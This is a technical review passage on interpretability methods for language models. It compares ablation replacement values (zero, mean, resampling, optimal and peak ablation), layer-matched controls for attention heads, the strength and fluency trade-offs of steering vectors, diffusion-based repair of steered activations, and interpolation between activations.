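The argument for the mean is that it is the best guess at the head's output when you don't know the prompt. For any constant *a*, the average squared error is

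E|*h*(*X*) − *a*|² = E|*r*(*X*)|² + |*m* − *a*|²

The first term is the same whatever constant you choose, and the second is zero only when *a* is the mean, so zero ablation adds an error of |*m*|². Li and Janson note that the argument also applies to the model's output if everything after the head is linear in the head's output and damage is measured as squared error. A 2026 survey, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, gives the more common justification, that the mean is less likely than zero to produce activations that never occur in normal use.

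The argument against using the mean is that it can be a value the model has never processed, even when it is a good estimate of the component's output. In the second network above, the head's mean output activates a unit that none of its real outputs activate. Li and Janson make the more general point that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute in a nonlinear model, and language models are far from linear.

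They also doubt that "off-distribution" is a useful criticism of replacement values for internal components, because the components are so closely related. You can often work out one neuron's value almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing it to nearly anything else creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Some of these combinations do no harm, since later layers may treat the old and new values as equivalent. A replacement can also be natural and still mislead the model, which is the main problem with resampling.

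### Resampling

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) makes the best-known case for replacing a component's output with its output on another input. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute what. If the hypothesis implies that two inputs are equivalent for some part, the method replaces that part's activation on one input with its activation on the other. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis get their activations from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

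Redwood Research argues that when researchers say a component doesn't matter, they most plausibly mean that the model may rely on the general range of values the component produces, but not on which value goes with which prompt. They can't mean that the model makes no use of the output at all, because replacing the output with an enormous number would break almost any real model. Resampling tests whether the model relies on that pairing, because it preserves the range of values but breaks their connection to the prompt. Zero and mean ablation also remove the variation, so they test a slightly different model.

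In the two-output example, resampling never triggers the hidden pathway and gives the same result for both networks. The swapped output is one the model normally produces, but its combination with the other activations may not be, for example if one head's output comes from a French prompt and the others come from a German one. Redwood Research reduces this problem by using the same random input for all the unimportant activations that feed into a given part, so that at least these are consistent with each other.

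Resampling also brings in misleading information. Li and Janson distinguish between deletion, where the model loses information about the prompt, and what they call spoofing, where the replacement inserts false information. They imagine a model that depends on one component to tell two inputs apart and is always certain of its answer. If the component's information disappeared, the model should give each answer a 50% chance, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component's output comes from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. Spoofing also explains why, in the first network in the table, resampling does more than twice as much damage as the constant 0, although both remove all the information about the prompt.

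The mismatch gets worse when the prompts differ in structure. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage when all the prompts used one sentence template, and much more when they used several templates, where the activation for "store" might replace the activation for a comma. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by pairing prompts that keep nearly every word in the same place, but such pairs can be hard to construct. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so almost every swapped activation comes from the wrong word.

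### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They search for the constant that reduces the model's performance on a task the least, to estimate how well the model could do without any information from the component.

No total ablation can do less damage than this constant. A replacement that has no connection to the prompt is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected damage from a random choice is an average of the damage from each constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful one. By the same reasoning, at least one of the head's natural outputs, used as a constant for every prompt, does no more damage than resampling. A researcher who wanted a natural constant could look for that one.

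There is no formula for the optimal constant, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean and reducing the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the normal ones. For an attention head, they search only among vectors that the head's output weights could produce. They leave the first token position unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every prompt.

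Li and Janson first tested the method on the sentences about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small usually completes the example above with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn.

| Method | Average damage | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
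|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, measured importance is 89% lower under optimal ablation than under zero ablation, and 67% lower than under mean ablation. The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods when suitable paired inputs exist. Optimal ablation produces the ranking closest to that of counterfactual ablation, and zero ablation produces the furthest.

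"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" concludes that spoofing causes most of the damage in zero, mean and resample ablation. Given the paper's definitions, this follows directly, because the optimal constant deletes just as much information but does far less damage. This result is good evidence that the usual methods exaggerate how much a model depends on individual components.

But the constant that minimises damage need not be a value the component ever outputs. In the second toy network, the best constant is about 0.64, and the head never writes 0.64 or 0. This constant works because it is far enough from 0 to keep C unlikely without committing the model fully to A. Low damage shows that the model can perform nearly as well without the head's information when given a carefully chosen constant, but not that it ever operates that way. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring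 out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for a task, but they think this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

The concern is greater when researchers ablate most of the model at once. Li and Janson also used their method to find circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that can perform a task without the rest of the model. On IOI, they kept 1,000 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections. Replacing the others with optimal constants did 62% less damage than replacing them with means, and 88% less than resampling them. But the constants contain around 19,000 numbers, all tuned for the task. Since they are the same for every prompt, they can't provide information about which name is right, though they might make the model more likely to produce names.

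Under the older methods, an automated search found smaller circuits that did 70% to 85% less damage than ones other researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the handmade ones improved on them by only 29% on IOI and 42% on a task about ordering years. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the handmade circuits were nearly right and that spoofing had made them look bad. Another possibility is that well-tuned constants make most reasonable circuits look good.

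The method gave sharper results on factual recall. Earlier researchers had hidden the subject of a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" by adding random noise to its tokens, then restored parts of the normal run to see which brought back the answer. When Li and Janson hid the subject with an optimal constant instead, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. Restoring groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

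Optimal ablation has since become a standard option. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains one vector per component for up to 1,000 steps and then uses these vectors to search for circuits. Because each vector is trained in advance with every other component intact, it may not be optimal once many others are ablated.

### When the choice changes the result

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed increasing numbers of feature maps from networks trained to classify small photographs. A feature map is the grid of values that one unit produces across an image. Setting the maps to zero hurt performance significantly less than setting them to their means, the opposite of what the best-guess argument predicts. A likely reason is that these networks used ReLU units, which output exactly zero whenever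 they are off. Later layers would then have processed zeros constantly, while the mean of a unit that is usually off and occasionally strongly active might hardly ever occur.

The best constant may be a neuron's most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested this in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, calling it peak ablation. They sorted each neuron's values into narrow bins and fixed the neuron at the midpoint of the fullest bin. With a random half of its attention neurons ablated, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 51.3% of the time using peaks, 49.7% using means and 48.0% using zeros. The intact model was correct 60.1% of the time. The differences between the constants are small, probably because most attention neurons have values centred on zero, where all three constants nearly coincide. In an image model, the three were statistically indistinguishable.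 In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peaks did worst of the three when 90% of the neurons were ablated, with 6.4% correct against 11.2% for zeros.

Resampling did much worse in Mistral, at 18% to 27%. But Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacements from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. Redwood Research argues for resampling from the same dataset, so these results are weak evidence against its argument.

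Peak ablation also has a version of the spoofing problem. Pochinkov and colleagues show a neuron in RoBERTa whose values cluster around two peaks, neither at zero. Fixing the neuron at the higher peak gives the model a value the neuron often takes, but that value is misleading for every input that belongs to the other cluster.

The choice of constant also affects which parts of a model researchers identify as important. In *Circuit Breaking* (2023), Li, Davies and Nadeau trained a program to find connections in GPT-2 whose removal would make its text less toxic. With zero ablation, it removed 12 of 11,611 connections, and with mean ablation it removed 84 for a similar effect. The two runs also used slightly different training settings, so the choice of constant may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher using these results to locate the source of toxicity would reach very different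 conclusions depending on which set they used.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied the problem more systematically. They retested a well-known circuit for IOI, whose discoverers had replaced everything outside it with means. By that test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The score was lower when they resampled instead of using means, or when they ablated at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit's specification. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Even using more prompts to compute the means raised the score.

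They argue that the disagreement arises partly because different replacements test different tasks. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt, so its useful output is entirely *m*. Zero ablation destroys this information and the program fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary.

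This had caused a misleading result in earlier work, which used resampling to find circuits automatically but graded them against the reference circuit for zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the three search methods to work on individual connections, as the third already did, and graded all three against the reference circuit for resampling. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name is needed, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that chooses between names.

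### Controls for ablated heads

Because almost any ablation does some damage, studies of attention heads increasingly compare the heads of interest with others from the same layers. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), an agent built on the language model Gemma 4 31B succeeded at a simulated cube-moving task in 63.3% of attempts. Zeroing a head chosen by the researchers reduced this to 10.0%. Zeroing a control head from the same layer reduced it to 46.7%, a drop of nearly 17 points that could have been mistaken for evidence of a special role if that head had been tested alone. The experiment used only one control head and 30 attempts per condition, so it is hard to know how much damage zeroing a typical head would do.

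Using more random controls gives a better estimate of the effect of ablating arbitrary heads. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses mean ablation and repeats its layer-matched control with ten random sets of heads. Matching by layer becomes difficult when researchers ablate a large share of the model. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablates up to 512 heads, about 27% of the total, including most of the heads in some late layers. Those layers have too few other heads to serve as controls, so the control set has to include some of the same heads.

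Controls can also show that the heads of interest weren't the most important ones. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that had become active when a model learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing between five and ten of these heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one question out of 30. Zeroing a comparison group, chosen for its role in answering trivia questions, reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. One of the four is multiple-choice, and even guessing should get some of its answers right, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

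*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives a careful account of what controls can establish. It begins with an error in existing code. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, and a matrix then mixes them. The code zeroed a slice of the vector after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The resulting importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the top five heads did not overlap.

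With the error fixed, Huang used 100 examples of a word-copying task to select the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and another 100 to test them. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets of either kind did as much damage as the selected five.

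But the same heads also mattered for arithmetic. Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying and got a difference of 0.139. About 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched it. The five heads are clearly important to GPT-2, but the evidence that they are specifically for copying is weak.

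Layer-matched controls don't solve the problem of the replacement value either. Two heads in the same layer can have mean outputs of very different sizes, and zeroing the one with the larger mean changes the residual stream more, whatever information that head carries. Huang acknowledges that zero is off-distribution and that mean ablation would have been a natural check.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing attention heads with replacing their outputs with their means. Zeroing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6%. Using their means lowered it by 36.3%, so most of the damage didn't depend on removing the constant part of their output. Zeroing five random heads lowered the score by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large. The means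 could still be unnatural values for these heads, although using them lowered scores on general tasks by only 1.0%, the same as zeroing.

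## Adding a steering vector

Steering adds a vector to a model's state, unlike ablation, which removes information from it. Researchers have to choose how large to make the vector, and most of the damage comes from making it too large.

### The recipe

To build a steering vector, researchers record activations at one layer for two sets of prompts, such as German prompts and English ones. They average each set and subtract:

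*v* = average over the German set − average over the English set

They then run the model on a new prompt and replace the activation *a* at the chosen layer with *a* + α*v*. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical version of this method. It splits 100 items in half, builds the vector from one half and tests it on the other. It rescales the vector to length 1 and adds α times the vector at layer 40, at every token position, which leaves half the network to process the change. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference between two outputs comes from α alone. A run with α at zero is the control.

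*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that some researchers record activations on prompts alone, some on prompts followed by answers, and some on answers alone. They may use the activation at the last token or average over the whole text. When Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. So one vector's success is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour along that exact direction.

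Luo and colleagues found that a steering vector often had to be at least as long as the activation it was added to. They therefore expressed its strength as *r*, the ratio of its length to the typical length of an activation, and tested ratios up to 2. The typical length was 11.6 at the layer they used in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

This ratio matters because normalisation rescales the steered activation to the usual length before the next layer processes it. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation, their sum is √(1 + *r*²) times as long as that activation, so rescaling shrinks the original activation's contribution to 1/√(1 + *r*²) of its normal size. That is 89% when *r* is 0.5, 71% when it is 1, and 45% when it is 2. Strong steering therefore leaves the model with a much weaker signal about the text it is processing, whether or not the steered state resembles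 a natural one.

### Matching the mean but not the shape

As before, the activation for an English prompt is an average plus a remainder, *m*ᴇ + *r*ᴇ. The steering vector is *m*ɢ − *m*ᴇ, with *m*ɢ the German average. Adding it at strength 1 gives

*m*ᴇ + *r*ᴇ + (*m*ɢ − *m*ᴇ) = *m*ɢ + *r*ᴇ

If you do this to all the English activations, their average becomes exactly the German average. But the activations still differ from one another as English ones do, because the remainders haven't changed.

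Suppose the German activations are (10, 3) and (10, −3) and the English ones are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The averages are (10, 0) and (0, 0), so the steering vector is (10, 0), and adding it moves the English activations to (13, 0) and (7, 0). Their average now matches the German average, but each is about 4.2 units from the nearest German activation. Adding the vector at strength 2 instead moves the English activations to (23, 0) and (17, 0), and their average is then 10 units past the German one.

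Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the remainder contains. If it contains mostly the topic of the prompt, and the model represents topics the same way in both languages, then *m*ɢ + *r*ᴇ should be close to the activation for the same prompt in German. If it also contains details of English grammar, the sum combines those details with *m*ɢ, and the model may never have processed the two together.

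Steering also keeps adding the same vector after it is no longer needed. Once a steered model has begun an answer in German, the text so far is enough to keep it in German, and new activations are already near the German average. Adding the vector at every position then moves them past that average.

The usual justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction. If that were exactly true, and the direction were independent of everything else, adding the vector would change only that concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes this hypothesis but says it is unclear precisely why steering works. Braun concludes that a single fixed shift is too simple for many behaviours, which would explain why steering that works on average has no effect on some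 prompts and the opposite effect on others. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a shift that depends on the current activation and can follow a curved path.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt could put the model in a steered state. Because natural activations are isolated points, a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them. The paper proves three theorems about the chance of that:

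- If the model's weights and the steering vector are both random, the probability of a match with any natural activation is zero.
- The probability is still zero if the vector is a difference of averages computed from the model's own activations, with at least two prompts in each set.
- Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the steered run and the natural run almost surely differ at the next position.

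The first theorem holds because at most *n*² vectors lead from one of *n* natural activations to another, and a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution will miss them all.

The second is harder because the same weights determine both the vector and the activations, which could in principle guarantee that a steered activation matches one the model computes. This happens when each set contains only one prompt. The vector is then the activation for prompt A minus the activation for prompt B, so adding it to B's activation gives A's exactly. This is why the theorem needs at least two prompts in each set.

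The proof defines a function *g* of the model's weights, the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one:

*g*(weights) = |natural activation for prompt *s*′ − steered activation for prompt *s*|²

If the model uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, *g* is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so a single setting of the weights where *g* is positive rules out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In the simplest, every layer leaves its input unchanged, so an activation is just a token's vector plus a position vector, and they choose these vectors so that the two sides can't be equal. Random initial weights therefore give *g* = 0 with probability zero, for this pair of prompts or any other. They extend the result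 to trained models using an earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that a finite amount of training keeps activations distinct.

The construction assumes that the prompts in the two sets vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Real prompts for chat models often break the second assumption, because the software puts the same marker tokens around each prompt. Some of these cases probably require a different construction but lead to the same conclusion.

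Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their search tries every token in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. They used two steering vectors, one related to refusal and one to a personality trait, with ten prompts for each. The search recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations.

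This failure adds little to the theorems. Nothing comes before the first token, so the natural activation there depends only on which token it is. The model can produce only one value at that position for each token in its vocabulary, and almost any shift will give a value that matches none of them. The search also considered only prompts of the same length as the original.

Picking the nearest token at each position, instead of requiring a match, usually returned the original prompt exactly, and the model responded to the reconstructed prompts as it does without steering. Even strong steering didn't bring the activation closer to a different prompt.

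Some geometry helps to explain this. Suppose the original activation is *a*, the steered one is *a* + *v*, and another prompt's activation is *a* + *d*. The squared distance from the steered state to the original is |*v*|², and to the other prompt it is

|*v* − *d*|² = |*v*|² − 2*v*·*d* + |*d*|²

The other prompt is closer only if *v*·*d* exceeds half of |*d*|². In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector for refusal is likely to be nearly at right angles to the differences between tokens, so *v*·*d* is small. The steered state then moves away from all the prompts, and however far it moves, the original remains the nearest.

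### How much unreachability matters

The theorems apply to a steering vector of any strength, even one a billionth as long as the activation. Exact unreachability therefore can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Whether a shift is harmful depends on how large it is compared with how sensitive the later layers are in that direction.

The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a format in which numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Adding a billionth to an entry near 1 changes nothing after rounding, so the steered state can be identical to the natural one. Mishra and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover rounding, though a version of Llama with weights compressed to 4 bits gave similar results in their experiments. They also leave open how close steered states come to natural ones.

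The same reasoning seems to extend to centroids and midpoints, although the paper doesn't prove it. The midpoint of two different activations can't equal either of them. It could equal a third prompt's activation only if the three were evenly spaced on a line, and there should be weights for which they aren't. If so, by the argument above, almost no weights would make them evenly spaced.

If so, the averages that work are as unreachable as those that fail. Shih and colleagues' hidden-bit edit is one that works, and the class-A average in Grant and colleagues' toy network is one that fails. To tell them apart, you need to know how the later layers respond.

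### Prompts that come close

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) tested whether a prompt can approximately reproduce a steered state. Akar recorded the activations that a German steering vector produces in four layers of a model, at the marker tokens between the user's prompt and the response. Akar then searched for a 20-token string that would produce similar activations when placed after an English prompt.

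The strings came close enough to the target to change the models' behaviour. Across four small models, they led to German answers for 86.7% to 100% of 30 prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest rate, adding the steering vector itself at the same positions produced German for 90%. But the match was inexact in every model, as the distance to the target levelled off before reaching zero.

Part of the remaining distance arises because the inputs had to be real tokens. Akar also optimised 20 input vectors without this restriction, and these came closer to the target. With a steering strength of 1, they raised the share of German answers in Gemma-2-2B from 53.3% to 96.7%. With a strength of 2, however, they produced only 70.0% German answers in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 96.7% for real tokens, because the model often gave an empty response. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong and pushed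 the activations to extreme values. If so, real tokens may have done better because they could not fully reproduce the vector's effect.

These results are consistent with the theorems, which rule out only exact matches. They show that a prompt's activations can be close enough to a steered state to produce the same behaviour, whereas Mishra and colleagues' search found no such prompt. The results differ partly because Akar allowed longer prompts and altered only positions after the added string, which the string can influence through attention. Mishra and colleagues steered every position, including the first. When Akar put the optimised string before the prompt, so that it could influence the prompt's tokens, also trying to match the steered activations at those tokens reduced the success rate from 60.0% to 33.3% at strength 2.

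Akar also tried the reverse, using the change in activations that a string causes as a steering vector. In Gemma-2-2B, adding the average change over all 30 prompts produced German for 80.0% of them at strength 2, while adding each prompt's own change produced German for 63.3%. Averaging may have removed effects specific to each string. Both figures are below the 86.7% for the strings themselves, perhaps because a model with the string in its prompt can keep attending to it throughout the answer.

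The evidence covers one language, 30 prompts and four layers. A string could match the vector only at the positions measured and produce German answers in a different way. The strings reproduced the vector's effect less well for refusal, the other behaviour tested.

### How quality falls with strength

Most studies find that stronger steering eventually makes the text worse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. For five of them, a moderate increase in strength made the questions fit the type better while fluency stayed high, but a large increase reduced fluency. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering on toxicity, fear and sadness levelled off as strength grew, while repetition and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose sharply. But *Beyond Steering Vector* describes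 fluency and instruction-following as declining steadily from the start.

The effect of steering depends on the method as well as the strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of steering a model towards compassion. At high strengths, one method increased the length of responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while the other two did not lengthen them. The paper also scores steered text by the probability the unsteered model assigns to it. This score is hard to interpret by itself, because successful steering should produce text that the unsteered model wouldn't have written.

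#### Validity decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to what they call validity decay in *Why Steering Works*. They gave a model questions with two prepared answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. They then calculated two scores from the model's probabilities for these answers. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Utility is log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the sum of the two probabilities.

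The explanation rests on several assumptions. Preference and utility are independent. Activations for inputs that the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. The later layers' ability to process an activation, its validity, never increases as it gets further from the manifold. Steering moves activations away from the manifold on average, and this is the main reason that quality falls. For positive strengths *m*, Xu and colleagues write average validity as

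*D*(*m*) = (1 + (*m* − *m*₊)²/*L*)^(−*p*)

Here *m*₊ is the strength at which the steered state meets the manifold, and *L* and *p* control how quickly validity falls on either side. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The predicted scores are

preference = (α*m* + β)*D*(*m*) + *b*

utility = β′*D*(*m*) + *b*′

where α now measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and the other letters are constants. Taking *m*₊ = 0, *L* = 16, *p* = 1, α = 1 and β′ = 8, with the remaining constants at zero, gives these values:

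| Strength | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

At first, preference rises almost in proportion to steering strength, while utility hardly changes. By a strength of 12, the model is worse at everything, including expressing the concept.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to results from two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and in most cases the fits explained more than 95% of the variation. But the researchers never measured the distance from an activation to a manifold. The preference curve has nine adjustable constants, six of them for validity, and the researchers chose its shape partly for convenience. A curve that flexible could fit many smooth rises and falls, whatever caused them.

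Predicting results on new questions is a harder test. With constants fitted on training questions, the utility curves for steering vectors usually still fitted well, but the preference curves did less well. For difference-of-averages vectors in the Gemma model, their average R² was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect prediction. On one dataset it was −0.14, which is worse than always guessing the mean.

The utility score also has a weakness, because it depends on the probability of two particular answers. It falls if a steered model gives more probability to a different answer that is just as good.

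#### Other explanations

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace steering failures to curvature, meaning how sharply a measure of the model's behaviour bends as the steering vector changes. They calculated the curvature in each direction and removed the part of the vector along the sharpest directions. The vector lost less than 3% of its length in typical settings and kept a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original. Its curvature fell by a factor of 4 in the median case and 12 at most. When they steered along the sharp directions, the behaviour moved the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs.

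A similarity of 0.974 means the removed part could be as much as 23% of the vector's length, which isn't negligible. But the two vectors move an activation almost equally far, and the later layers are much more sensitive to one than to the other. A theory based only on distance wouldn't explain this difference. Both explanations could be true, since sharp directions might be the ones that leave the manifold fastest.

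Normalisation is a simpler explanation that doesn't require a manifold. A long steering vector reduces the original activation's share of what the next layer reads, so the model may lose information about the prompt. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes leaving the manifold as only a possible cause of lost fluency. It tests a transformer whose layers keep a limited number of active features and discard the rest, which could filter out unnatural parts of a steered state. This model's peak score for expressing the target concept was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and it lost fluency more slowly. These results fit the manifold explanation, but the filter also changes how the model works even when it isn't steered.

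### Moving steered activations back

If steering harms fluency by producing unnatural activations, making those activations more natural should help. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion activations, and it offers a way to do this.

During training, they mixed each real activation *z* with random noise ε to get (1 − *t*)*z* + *t*ε, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The diffusion model learned to predict ε − *z*, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate an activation, it starts from pure noise at *t* = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until *t* = 0. To repair a steered activation, it starts partway:

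1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual.
2. Rescale each entry using the mean and standard deviation of natural activations.
3. Replace the result with an equal mixture of itself and random noise, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise over a schedule of 20 points from *t* = 0.5 to *t* = 0, using the model's prediction at each step.
5. Undo the rescaling and pass the activation to the next layer.

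The noise hides the finer details of the steered activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with details typical of natural activations. The broad features survive, ideally including the concept that the steering vector added. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but also removes more of the original information.

Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations, to check how natural the diffusion model's activations are. They also tested sparse autoencoders on the easier task of reconstructing real activations instead of generating new ones from noise.

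| Activations compared with a real set | Distance, Llama 1B | Distance, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Another real set (sampling floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The best diffusion model closes 82% of the gap between the autoencoder and the floor for Llama 1B, but only 23% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which most of the steering examples come from. Larger diffusion models did better, with the distance for Llama 1B falling from 0.68 to 0.53 as the diffusion models grew from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters.

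The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it can miss differences that affect the model's computation. Finlayson and colleagues' synthetic activations matched the mean and covariance of natural ones, so they would score about as well as a real set, yet many layers processed them differently. A more direct check is to put natural activations through the noise-and-repair procedure and measure how much the model's loss increases. In Llama 8B, the procedure preserved most of the information the model uses for its predictions, increasing the loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.

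#### The gains in fluency

Luo and colleagues tested the repair on steering towards positive sentiment, three personality traits and 500 features from a sparse autoencoder. They varied the steering strength and used a language model or a specialised classifier to score how strongly the text expressed the concept. At the same level of fluency, text generated with repaired activations generally expressed the concept more strongly than text generated with unrepaired ones. This comparison matters because a repair that only undid part of the steering would also improve fluency, but it would weaken the concept.

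The repair also allowed stronger steering. In Llama 8B, the vector for positive sentiment could be 1.6 times as long as a typical activation with the repair, compared with 1.2 times without it, at the same fluency. For one personality trait, the strength could rise from 2 to 3 at the same fluency, although that fluency was only 34 out of 100. The repair helped most when the vector was at least as long as a typical activation, as you would expect if longer vectors produce less natural states.

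*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* instead moves activations along a fitted curve from the start, and this also produces outputs closer to the model's natural ones than straight-line steering does.

#### Fluency and mechanism

Better fluency is reasonable evidence that unnatural activations caused some of the damage, but much weaker evidence that the repaired model produces the behaviour as it normally would.

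Fluency can improve without any repair to the model's internal state. *A Coin Flip Per Token* adds a penalty for repeating earlier tokens when the model chooses its next one, and reports a consistent and sizeable benefit even though the penalty doesn't directly alter the activations.

A repaired state can also be natural but unsuited to the prompt, because the diffusion model learned what activations on web text look like in general and never receives the original, unsteered activation. In one example, Luo and colleagues gave Llama 8B a cubic equation to solve while steering with a feature for proper nouns and dates. With the repair, the model wrote an invented history of a famous equation, which fits the feature's description, instead of solving the one in the prompt.

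The method also repairs each token position separately, so every activation could be typical by itself while the combination across positions is one that no text would produce. Luo and colleagues list both limitations and suggest modelling several tokens together and giving the diffusion model the unsteered activation.

Finally, their steering experiments score only the text. A fluent answer could come from a hidden pathway, or from later layers moving the state into a different stable region. To show that the repair restores the usual mechanism, researchers would need to compare the steered model's internal activity with that of an unsteered model given an ordinary prompt for the same behaviour. They could check, for example, whether the same attention heads matter in both cases and whether changing the prompt affects the behaviour in the same way.

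## Interpolating between two activations

Steering pushes an activation in a fixed direction, whereas interpolation moves it towards another activation. If the two activations are *a* and *b*, the point a fraction *t* of the way along the straight line between them is

(1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*

This equals *a* + *t*(*b* − *a*), the result of steering *a* with the vector *b* − *a* at strength *t*. Steering often overshoots its target, but an interpolated point always lies between *a* and *b*. If both are natural, it seems reasonable to expect the points between them to be natural too, and to mean something in between.

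### Chords and midpoints

Geometry gives one reason to doubt that the midpoint of two activations corresponds to anything a model computes. If both activations have length *L* and the angle between them is θ, their midpoint has length *L* cos(θ/2). For example, the midpoint of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), which has length 7.07. Normalisation restores the length to 10, giving (7.07, 7.07), so the next layer receives each component at 71% of its usual strength instead of 50%. It also receives both components together, which may never happen naturally.

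Linear interpolation has a further problem when concepts lie on a curve. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. A straight line between two days cuts across the inside of the circle instead of following it.

| Pair | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Length of arc ÷ length of chord |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 0.62 | 1.15 |
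| Monday and Thursday | 0.22 | 1.38 |

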